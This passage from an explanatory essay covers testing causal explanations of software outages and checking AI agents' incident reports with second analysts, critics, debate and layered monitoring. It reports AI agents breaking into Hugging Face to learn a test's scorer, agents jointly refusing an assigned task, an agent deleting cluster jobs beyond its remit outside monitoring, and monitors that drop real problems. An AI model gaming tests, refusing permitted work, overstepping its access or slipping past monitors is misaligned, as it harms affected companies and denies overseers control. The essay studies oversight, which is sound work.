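The timing is better evidence, though weaker than it looks. The shop releases software about six times in an eight-hour day. If the releases are well spaced, 90 of the day's 480 minutes fall within fifteen minutes after a release, so about a fifth of outages with other causes will begin in those minutes too. The likelihood ratio of release to disk is therefore 80/20, or 4. If the shop released once a week, the ratio would be more than 100.

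A doubling of requests during an outage fits a surge in demand best, but customers whose orders fail try again, so requests rise in other outages too. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes a real case. One kind of outage there begins when servers lose a cache of saved calculations and have to redo a great deal of work. On his graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear. Every time he asks Claude about such a graph, it blames the extra requests and recommends more servers, though he has corrected it six or seven times. A written note fixes this one case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in the other 99 cases. He says a new colleague would immediately believe Claude's explanation. This is one engineer's experience, but he works for the company that makes the model and has little reason to exaggerate its faults.

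The slow disk writes change the picture most. For the release against the disk, the whole calculation is

12/3 × 4 × 1 × 1/9 = 16/9

The odds of the release against the disk start at 12 to 3. The timing multiplies them by 4, the doubled requests by 1 and the slow writes by 10/90. The release is still more likely than the disk, but the slow writes have cut its odds from 16 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. This multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the cause. If the agent also listed "saving an order took longer", she should not count it separately, because slow writes would make saving slow whatever had caused them.

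Her percentages are rough guesses, so she should check which of them affect the result most. If the new code writes a lot of extra data, the chance of slow writes, assuming the release is the cause, might be 30 percent instead of 10. The probability that the release is the cause would then be 74 percent instead of 49. Asking the release's author how much data it writes is a much better use of ten minutes than looking at the timeouts again.

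The starting odds given to each explanation need similar care. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds to failures in the company's software-testing system and begins each investigation by reading a log of past incidents. This is sensible, but the agent also writes the log, so a wrong diagnosis that nobody catches will make the same diagnosis look more likely next time.

### Filling in the table, and who thinks of the rivals

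Intelligence analysts have used a similar table for decades. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, described the method, called analysis of competing hypotheses, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, sets aside evidence that fits them all, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

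Trials of the method have found little benefit. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. David Mandel and colleagues tested fifty intelligence analysts in 2018, and those who had just learned the method judged probabilities slightly less accurately than those who had not. In a 2019 study by Mandeep Dhami and colleagues, trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent. Martha Whitesmith's experiments, also from 2019, found no significant reduction in confirmation bias.

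If the engineer marks every entry in the outage table with a chance of 20 percent or less as inconsistent, the release and the disk get one mark each and tie. The marks don't show that slow writes are stronger evidence against the release than the timing is against the disk, or how often each cause occurs. Using numbers avoids this problem, but people also make mistakes with numbers. In Mandel's study, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61 percent. The engineer could copy this by having two colleagues fill in the table separately.

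The trials give good reason not to expect a better answer from filling in a table. They are less relevant to whether the table helps people choose what to look at next, and the trained analysts in Mandel's study were better at judging which information was useful. Most of this research also supplied the hypotheses, whereas during an outage someone has to think of them.

Even a long list can leave out the real cause. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares methods for diagnosing software failures. In one of them, a program lists up to fifteen candidate causes and a language model ranks them. The true cause was on the list in only 57.8 percent of cases, so even a perfect model would have failed in the rest. The engineer's three percentages add up to 100 only because she has assumed that one of her three explanations is right. She should add a fourth column for "something else", and give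 it more weight if the evidence would be surprising under every listed cause.

She can also ask the agent for the strongest rival to its own account. Some psychological evidence supports this kind of question. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students evaluate research on the death penalty. Telling the students to be unbiased did little to reduce their bias, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction helped much more. An agent may respond with a second fluent story, and by the conjunction rule, adding vivid details to a story can't make it more probable. It is better to ask for the strongest rival together with one record that would look different if the rival were true.

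Gary Klein's premortem, which he described in 2007, works on the same principle. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed, and each writes down why. To test an explanation this way, the engineer could ask her colleagues to imagine that it's next month and they've learned the release didn't cause the outage, and then ask them what did. A colleague who would not have challenged the report may now mention the disk.

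In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people reviewed a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than listing its weaknesses did. However, the experiment measured confidence, and people are no better off for doubting a correct explanation. A premortem is worth ten minutes as a way to find candidate explanations, but it isn't by itself a reason to believe any of them.

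### Three tests of a cause

The engineer now puts the probability that a release was the cause at 49 percent, a disk at 28 percent and a surge at 23 percent. Rereading the agent's report won't help her tell which explanation is right, but she can run three tests, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it costs | When she can't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what an unread record contains | Minutes | The record is gone, someone else holds it, or the agent has already used it |
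| Compare with cases where the release was absent | An hour or so | Every server had the release, or the servers affect one another |
| Undo the release | A lost feature and some risk to live orders | The outage is over, or the old version can't read data the new one has written |

A prediction helps test an explanation only if it wouldn't also follow from the rival explanations. More timeouts later in the afternoon would fit all three causes. But if the disk is failing, the database server's error log should list blocks of data that the disk could not read. The engineer gives this an 80 percent chance if the disk is to blame and 2 percent if it isn't. Finding such errors would raise the probability that the disk is to blame from 28 to 94 percent, and finding none would lower it to 7 percent, so either result would help her judge the cause. She should write the prediction down before she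 searches the log, because almost any log contains something she could fit to her explanation afterwards.

Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the many Hugging Face attackers that stopped at once early on 12 July. The agents had started at different times, and the investigators had not seen them discuss a moment when many budgets would run out. This is sound probabilistic reasoning, since separate budgets would rarely run out together. If an outside process did kill the agents, their transcripts should break off in the middle of their work. The investigators did not check the transcripts' endings for this, and some endings had been lost.

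The engineer can't open the error log either, because a hosting company runs the database server and won't send the log until the next day. Instead, she compares the shop's six order servers. Only three had the new release, and the other three failed just as often. This is evidence against the release being the cause, but it isn't decisive, because all six servers share one database and bad code on three of them could have tied it up and slowed the rest. She estimates a 30 percent chance of seeing this result if the release was to blame and a 95 percent chance if it wasn't.

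The previous Friday, the shop received as many requests per minute as during the surge and handled them without errors. That would be surprising if this much traffic were enough to bring it down.

Finally, she tries **an intervention** and undoes the release. The errors continue.

| Result | Chance of it if release / surge / disk | Release | Surge | Disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | – | 49% | 23% | 28% |
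| Servers without the release failed as often | 30 / 95 / 95% | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| Equal traffic on Friday caused no errors | 90 / 20 / 90% | 32% | 11% | 57% |
| Undoing the release changed nothing | 10 / 90 / 90% | 5% | 15% | 80% |

The release became a more likely explanation when the Friday comparison weakened the case for the surge, although she had learned nothing new about the release itself. Ruling out one explanation makes all the others more likely, so an agent can make the one it favours look stronger by refuting a weak alternative.

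An intervention is stronger evidence than a comparison because the engineer chooses when it happens. In a comparison, servers with and without a release may differ in other ways, or a hidden cause may produce both the supposed cause and the failure. Neither possibility would easily explain errors that stop when she removes the release and return when she puts it back.

Even if undoing the release had stopped the errors, something else might have caused them. If the errors had only a 10 percent chance of stopping under the other causes, the probability that the release was the cause would have risen from 32 to 81 percent. But undoing a release also restarts the servers, which clears their queues. If a restart alone would end half of the outages with other causes, the probability would have risen to only 46 percent. She could test whether a restart is enough by restarting one server without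 changing its code. The report on the earlier checkout failure has the same gap, because undoing the configuration change may also have reset the stuck database connections.

Anthropic's article describes a more convincing test. About 44 tests on a new service had stopped running, and Claude traced this to a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off, that someone had turned on that morning. The engineer asked a colleague to turn it off. Three minutes later, Claude reported that the rules telling the system to skip those tests were gone and that the error rate was back to normal. Because the rules disappeared too, coincidence is a much less likely explanation than if Claude had checked only the error rate. The article promotes a product, so it is no guide to how often Claude gets this right.

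During a live outage, she will often undo a recent release before working through any of this, which is sensible if undoing it is quick and safe. She should still save the logs first and note the exact time of the change, or she will lose much of what she could have learned from the test.

### When nobody can rerun the event

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates what investigators can learn about motive without an intervention. In July 2026, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the early account that OpenAI's agents broke in to steal solutions to their test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Either motive would explain why the agents looked for records of other test runs, so that behaviour doesn't help decide between the two accounts.

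Two other facts favour the investigators' account. The agents had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved they had broken into their target. Within hours of founding their message board, and more than two days before the main attack, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Many were also very confident that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents in this position had little use for stolen answers, but they still needed to know what the scorer would accept. Some agents may have had both motives.

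OpenAI could have tested the account directly by telling a new group of agents exactly how the scorer worked and watching whether they still targeted Hugging Face. But the investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. Conclusions about that model's motives therefore rest on transcripts of what it wrote and did.

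Wijk and colleagues say that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and they cite an estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the tests' target programs were impossible to exploit as intended. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing agents whose tasks were impossible with agents whose tasks were not. That comparison was difficult too. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts mostly left out those that never found the message board. The missing transcripts might have settled the question with fairly little work.

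METR had proposed a much fuller investigation in late July, just before this one began. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions, how their reasoning changed, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would remove that cause.

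The access METR asks for would make all three tests possible. Investigators could search the training data for similar incidents, which would test predictions about where the behaviour came from. They could also run the models in similar situations, changing one condition at a time. METR also suggests ablations, in which developers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. The full process could take weeks or months, and METR accepts that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

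The August investigation was narrower. It did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Reruns and ablations would help most with these questions.

METR's proposal is the right standard for a serious incident, but it is hard to carry out. Removing data from a large model's training means repeating at least part of that training, and results from a cheaper experiment on a small model may not apply to the large one. The attack also grew out of exchanges among hundreds of agents, so a single agent in a rerun might never do anything similar. At a minimum, a company could keep the model available until investigators have finished, which costs far less than retraining it.

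### How often AI agents establish the cause

Researchers have measured how well AI agents diagnose software failures, and some researchers score the causal path separately from the final answer. *OpenRCA*, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, gave models 335 failures to diagnose and more than 68 gigabytes of records from three companies' systems. In early tests, the best model solved about 11 percent, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that an agent built for the benchmark often left files unread and tended to choose the first anomaly it found.

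OpenRCA's labels named only the cause, so a lucky guess scored as well as a proper investigation. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added the path from cause to symptom for 500 failures. The faults had been introduced deliberately, so the team could follow each one forward through the system instead of reasoning backwards from the errors. On average, eleven models found the exact set of causes in only 20.7 percent of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0 percent of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5 percent.

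*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) gives the example of a company's revenue figure that is $3 million too low because of out-of-date exchange rates. One agent inspects the rates and the payments that use them. Another reads only the revenue figure and a log, then guesses that the rates are the cause. Both agents identify the right cause, but only the first has shown how the rates led to the error.

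*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. It listed the facts needed to confirm each diagnosis, allowed for different ways of establishing them, and checked whether the agent had seen them all. The last column below gives the share of right answers that fell short of each benchmark's standard. The first two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Models | Right answers | Support required | Right answers without it |
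|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Average of eleven | 76.0% | A verified path from cause to symptom | 19% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5, on two systems | 68% on each | Every necessary fact | 49% and 43% |
| Kwok and colleagues | Average of seven | 48% | At least half of the records on one accepted path | 18% |

The rates differ partly because they are based on different standards. Kwok and colleagues also recognise only one path for each failure, so an agent that found another valid path may appear to have guessed. And an agent can open the right record without using it. Even so, an overseer who learns that an agent's diagnoses are usually right should not assume that the reasons in its reports are equally good.

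*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study, analysed 5,000 investigations by AI agents of faults in a train-ticket booking system. The best combination of model and agent software, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right service in 90 percent of cases. The study also scored the causal links each agent reported on a scale from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and false links. Even when the agents named the right service, no combination averaged more than 0.67. Replacing a weaker model with Sonnet in the same software raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points but raised the causal score only from 0.66 to 0.67. In this comparison, the better model found the faulty service more often but explained how the fault spread only slightly better, though newer models may improve on this.

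Lu and colleagues then examined 154 wrong diagnoses from that software, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with the weaker model, Qwen 3.5.

| What went wrong | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Did not test the claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% |
| Did not compare with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly too much | 42% | 33% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite later conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |
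| Did not check that the cause came before the symptom | 4% | 9% |

The agents almost always checked the order of events, so the engineer gains little by confirming that the release came before the errors. Her time is better spent comparing the incident with a healthy period and checking the causal link itself. In another of Lu and colleagues' cases, a failing disk slowed a whole system, but the agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy and never checked the storage servers.

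The researchers turned their list of failures into instructions and tools that make an agent survey the available data first and audit its reasoning before it answers. This raised accuracy in all fourteen combinations they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. In the runs whose failures they coded, the share with an untested link fell from 57.3 to 44.7 percent, which is still very high. Misreadings of what the data meant did not become significantly rarer, so an agent that follows the instructions and opens the disk's records may still misread them.

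## Using other AI systems to check the story

The engineer can't be sure that the analysis agent read the disk's records correctly, even if she gives it good instructions. Checking them herself takes hours, so she might ask other AI systems to do it. She can set this up in four common ways, each of which still requires some judgment from her.

| Arrangement | What the AI systems do | What the engineer still has to judge |
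|---|---|---|
| Second analyst | One works from the logs without seeing the first account | Which account is right where they differ, and what it means when they agree |
| Critic | One looks for faults in the first account | Which of its objections are real |
| Debate | Two argue for rival explanations in front of her | Which has the better evidence, and whether both are wrong |
| Layered summaries | Some summarise the logs, others summarise the summaries, and only alerts reach her | What the lower layers dropped |

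### A second analyst that hasn't seen the answer

For Tuesday's outage, she would give a second agent the full logs, the time of the failure and the same question, but not the first agent's report. If the second agent names the disk as the cause and the first named the release, she knows which records to open. She should compare the key claims as well as the conclusions. Both agents might name the release, but one might report that the release used up the database connections and the other that it wrote too much data. At least one of those explanations is probably wrong, even though the reports seem to agree.

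The second agent should not see the first report because AI checkers are easily persuaded. *Hodoscope*, a post introducing a tool for supervising AI agents, describes checkers that often accepted agents' sophisticated excuses for cheating on their tasks, possibly because developers train agents and checkers in similar ways. The agent that softened the account of the malicious proposal to Hugging Face was also reviewing another agent's version of events.

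Agents that share notes can also influence each other. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) describes a case from a risk report by Anthropic. Several agents were looking for training data that might make a model misbehave without human reviewers noticing. One wrote in their shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with the task, and the others then refused to do it too. A human supervisor found out after three days, because the work was going slowly. The refusals may have been reasonable, but they were not independent of each other, and diagnoses written in a shared notebook would not be either.

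### When two checkers miss the same fault

A second checker is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers misses a fault 20 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If they tend to miss the same faults, their errors are correlated. For two checkers with the same miss rate *q* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses,

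P(both miss) = *q*<sup>2</sup> + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

With a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or about 14 percent.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss the fault | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Adding more checkers may not help much. A correlation of 0.6 between checkers' misses could arise because 13 percent of faults are undetectable by any model of this kind, while each checker independently misses 8 percent of the remaining faults. A third checker would then reduce the share of faults that all of them miss from 13.6 to 13.1 percent, and ten checkers together would still miss 13 percent. Three fully independent checkers would together miss less than 1 percent.

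A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. If it misses 40 percent of faults, independently of the first, the two together miss 8 percent. With the more accurate checker, whose errors are correlated with the first's, the two miss 14 percent. For the engineer, the less accurate checker might be a simple program that compares every reading with its written limit, or a colleague with half an hour to spare.

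Published research suggests that AI systems share many errors, though how many depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. Correlations between human forecasters' errors usually range from 0.1 to 0.3. The study concludes that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one.

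These figures probably overstate the problem for reading logs. When something happens that nobody could have foreseen, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently, but the cause of an outage has usually left some trace that a good analyst could find. The human range also comes from earlier research that used different questions, and the models are now old.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is a better fit for checking. On one of its sets of multiple-choice questions, this happened about 60 percent of the time, compared with about a third if each model had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

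The engineer should therefore prefer a second analyst from another company. In MessageBoardAuditBench, for example, OpenAI's models shared a blind spot about where the agents came from. But this may help less as models improve, because better models from different companies increasingly make the same mistakes.

Her team can estimate the correlation for its own checkers. Suppose it gives both checkers past incident reports known to contain fifty errors. If each checker misses ten errors and seven of those are the same, then 14 percent of the errors get past both, and the correlation is about 0.6. With only fifty errors the estimate is rough, and it is probably too low because the fifty leave out any errors that nobody has found yet.

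### Critics that find real faults and invent others

A critic reads the report and looks for problems in it. This takes less work than a second analysis and gives the engineer specific objections to follow up. But the critic needs access to the logs. With only the report, it can notice a contradiction but can't tell that the report left out the second data centre.

In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described them, and the researchers rewarded the model for critiques that pointed the bugs out. The model caught more bugs than people paid to review code. For code with mistakes that a language model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

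The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. This supports having a person review the objections, at least for code. A reviewer can often run a program to see whether a bug is real, but it is harder to check an objection to a claim about what caused a past event.

False objections can outnumber real ones even when the critic is fairly good. Suppose a report makes forty claims, two of them wrong, and the critic objects to 80 percent of the wrong claims and 10 percent of the right ones. On average it will raise 1.6 real objections and 3.8 false ones, so about 30 percent of its objections will be real. If each objection takes ten minutes to deal with, the engineer will need nearly an hour for all of them.

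Telling a model to attack the report makes this worse, because a model told to find faults will usually produce some. For each objection, she can ask for a supporting log line and an assessment of whether the conclusion would change if the objection were right. She can leave objections with no log line until last. She shouldn't reject a report because it drew many objections, since a long, specific report gives a critic more to object to.

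### Two systems debating before a human

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped defending a lie would be harder than exposing one, so that the judge could reach the right answer to a question too difficult to answer alone.

Most debate experiments have used reading comprehension. The debaters can read a long story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate, and 74 percent of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

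Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor the arguments. A program confirmed that each quotation came from the story, so debaters could choose misleading quotations but not invent them.

Later work shows that much of the benefit depends on this set-up. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise the results of that comparison were mixed.

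In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people who already held strong opinions to judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI systems argue opposite sides or one AI adviser. The judges were about 10 percent more accurate with debate. People with mainstream beliefs gained most, while sceptics improved by less than 5 percent. An engineer who is already committed to an explanation can expect some help from a debate, but she may not change her mind.

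Her situation resembles the reading experiments in one useful way, because the debaters can read all the logs and she can't. One could argue that the release caused the problem and the other that the disk did, and a program could check every line they quote against the logs. If the first debater relies on the timing of the release, the second has a reason to point out that the shop releases software six times a day.

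But the experiments gave judges a choice between two answers, one of which was right. If a surge of customers caused the outage, a debate over whether the release or the disk caused it would give her only wrong answers. She could add a third debater, but she would still have to think of the surge or have a system suggest it. The debaters may also share a mistake, such as relying on times from a faulty clock, and then neither will dispute it.

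Long arguments are also hard to judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes described debates in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument with at least one false step, and the honest debater can't say which step is false. The judge then can't tell this argument from a sound one that is merely complicated. Outages usually have shorter causal chains than the problems Barnes had in mind, so the engineer can limit the risk by having each side base its argument on a few log lines she can read herself.

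### Teams that review one another

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams achieved more of their business goals but behaved less ethically than a single agent. It seems natural to have team members check one another's work, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) built on the earlier paper by testing whether this makes teams as careful as a single agent.

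In their main test, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of one project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. The researchers ran most arrangements about thirty times with each of five Claude models.

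The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each coder's work. They tried separate reviewers, peer review among the coders, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

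The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it. In a second test, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, this combination brought four of the five models to within a few points of a single agent's score. The fifth still scored 8 points lower than the single agent.

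Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members ran the whole program on real data less often, so they were less likely to see that it missed sick patients. When they did see it, they were less likely to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4.

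That analysis is persuasive but not conclusive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled these behaviours in the transcripts and had access to each program's score. It had to quote evidence for every label, but the scores may still have biased it towards finding neglect in the runs that went badly. The explanation also fitted the recommender less well. All the models came from one company, and the agents were building software under conflicting goals rather than checking an account of the past.

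Still, the finding applies to the common practice of splitting a long report among several checkers. If the engineer gives each of eight checkers one section, all eight may correctly approve their sections without any of them checking whether the release could have caused failures on servers that never received it. She should make one checker responsible for the whole explanation, give it all the logs, and ask it to report any problem it finds in any section.

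### Layers of summaries

When the record is too long for one system to read at once, some agents summarise parts of it and others summarise the summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses this method to flag harmful uses of its models for human review, and calls the work early research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a similar system for monitoring the company's own use of Claude. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives a condensed version in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One Claude model reads the reasoning and output of the most common kinds of agent. Another reads a 25 percent sample of coding agents' potentially consequential actions, with the instructions that led to them, and much smaller samples of most other traffic. Both look for problems such as deception, sabotage and weakened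 security. A later stage filters out common false alarms and uses layered summaries to pick the most worrying cases. Researchers then read about fifty records of agents' work each week.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the company's tests, the later stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the real problems. Without this stage, fifty false alarms a week would become more than 9,000, so it is hard to do without. But a company that reported only the first stage's results would hide the real problems discarded later. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticized Anthropic's earlier reporting for giving the share of planted bad transcripts that monitors flagged but not the share that reached a person.

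Losses multiply from one layer to the next. Suppose a system reads a quarter of the records, flags 90 percent of the real problems in them, keeps half of those after filtering, and mentions 80 percent of the remainder in its top summary. The chance that a person hears about any one problem is then

0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 9 percent

If the same problem occurs in a hundred records and the filter loses records at random, someone will almost certainly hear of it. But if the filter always mistakes that kind of problem for a false alarm, a hundred occurrences are no easier to find than one. Mowshowitz similarly thinks random losses are probably acceptable but predictable ones are not.

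Some information never enters the bottom layer. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent working for an Anthropic employee that started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The company's monitoring did not cover any of these agents. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

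Other information disappears because it looks unimportant by itself. If the engineer's shop used layered summaries, the summary for each of its six order servers might mention "a few brief timeouts, recovered". The next layer could reasonably leave out these minor problems, although together they would have pointed to the database disk that all six servers share. Summaries can also drop uncertainty. "Probably caused by the release" in one layer may become "caused by the release" in the next, and an overseer at the top can't tell that anyone was unsure.

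### Sampling below the top

An overseer can look for these losses by sampling the material that did not reach her. She should choose items at random from each layer and read the raw records behind them. She should also trace one or two alerts back to their raw records to see what changed as they were passed up.

A random sample can reveal that a filter is badly wrong, but it can't rule out that the filter has dropped some real problems. If she reads sixty discarded items and finds no real problem, the true share could still be nearly 5 percent, by the same calculation she used for clean spot checks, or up to 450 problems in 9,000 discarded items. It makes sense to take most of the sample from items that one layer flagged and a later layer dropped, because real problems should be more common there than in the record as a whole.

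She can also check whether the layers pass on cases she already knows about. Anthropic had a chance to do this after Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first had AI agents search for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The agents gathered about 141,000, and a scan of these found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

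Anthropic then ran a much wider search, covering 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The second search was better because its first stage used a simple, broad rule. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a scan that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew about them when it ran the scan, so they were an easier test than incidents nobody had seen. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside the team had chosen the test cases.

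### Judging what matters

Checking whether a log contains a certain line is easier than judging whether an investigation went in a sensible direction. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures a similar judgement by asking AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, many in answer to questions based on real ones. Experienced researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident in their preference and the scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

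The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are strong at long practical tasks.

With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. A reader of the *TASTE* post also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable had little chance to think or look things up. Fable did better, at 69 percent, when the two proposals in a pair answered different questions. Models may pay too much attention to how directly a proposal answers the question when both proposals address the same one.

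The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would work. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with one another only an estimated 53 percent of the time. After discussion, agreement on strongly held preferences was 68 percent, partly because discussion cleared up some misreadings of the proposals. These results are a good reason to have two engineers discuss a disputed report before deciding, and to doubt a checker's approval of an investigation's general approach. They are little evidence of how well a model can check a particular claim against a log.

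### Whether AI checks are enough

The main argument for AI checkers is that they can read much more than people can. An engineer who reads two hundred random log lines will usually miss a rare kind of event. A checker that reads every line and recognises 80 percent of the faults it sees is far more likely to find it. It will also read the fiftieth report of the week as closely as the first.

Suppose the shop's agent writes fifty incident reports a week and gets one in twenty wrong, or 2.5 on average. A checker that disputes 80 percent of the wrong reports and 10 percent of the right ones will dispute about seven, two of which will be wrong. At half an hour each, the engineer can look into all seven in an afternoon, and she will know where in the logs to start. Her three full reviews a week take longer and usually find nothing.

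That is a strong argument for running a checker on every report, but not for dropping the human reviews. The checker passes the other 43 reports, and on average one of them is wrong every two weeks. A second checker with correlated errors will catch only about a third of those mistakes. If the engineer reviews one random undisputed report each week and catches a third of the errors in the reports she reads, she will find one of these mistakes about once in five years.

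Human review at that rate is therefore a poor way to find the errors that AI checkers share, but it keeps the engineer in practice and gives her an independent view of the highest-stakes incidents, where she should spend most of her review time. In some places, people may be giving up human review quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 now reviews code changes at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz infers that humans no longer do most of that reviewing.

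The shop will learn about most shared errors when an outage it thought it had fixed happens again. The team should then reopen the old report and record which checkers approved it. After a year or two, the team would have a list of errors that every checker missed, and could use that list to choose a checker that catches them.

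## Measuring whether overseers still understand, and when to start again

An error in a report may go unnoticed for months, until an outage returns. Until then, a team's main record of human oversight is often an approval log, which lists who accepted each report and when. The engineer's log might show fifty approvals in a week. If the agent gets one report in twenty wrong, a reviewer who caught every error would approve all fifty in only about 8 percent of weeks (0.95<sup>50</sup>). If the engineer approved every report for a month, that would suggest she is missing errors. But the log doesn't show which errors she missed, or whether she tested each explanation or only read the headlines.

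### Active, confident and wrong

A more detailed log could include the files she opened and the questions she asked the agent, but an experiment with programmers suggests that this would help less than one might expect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

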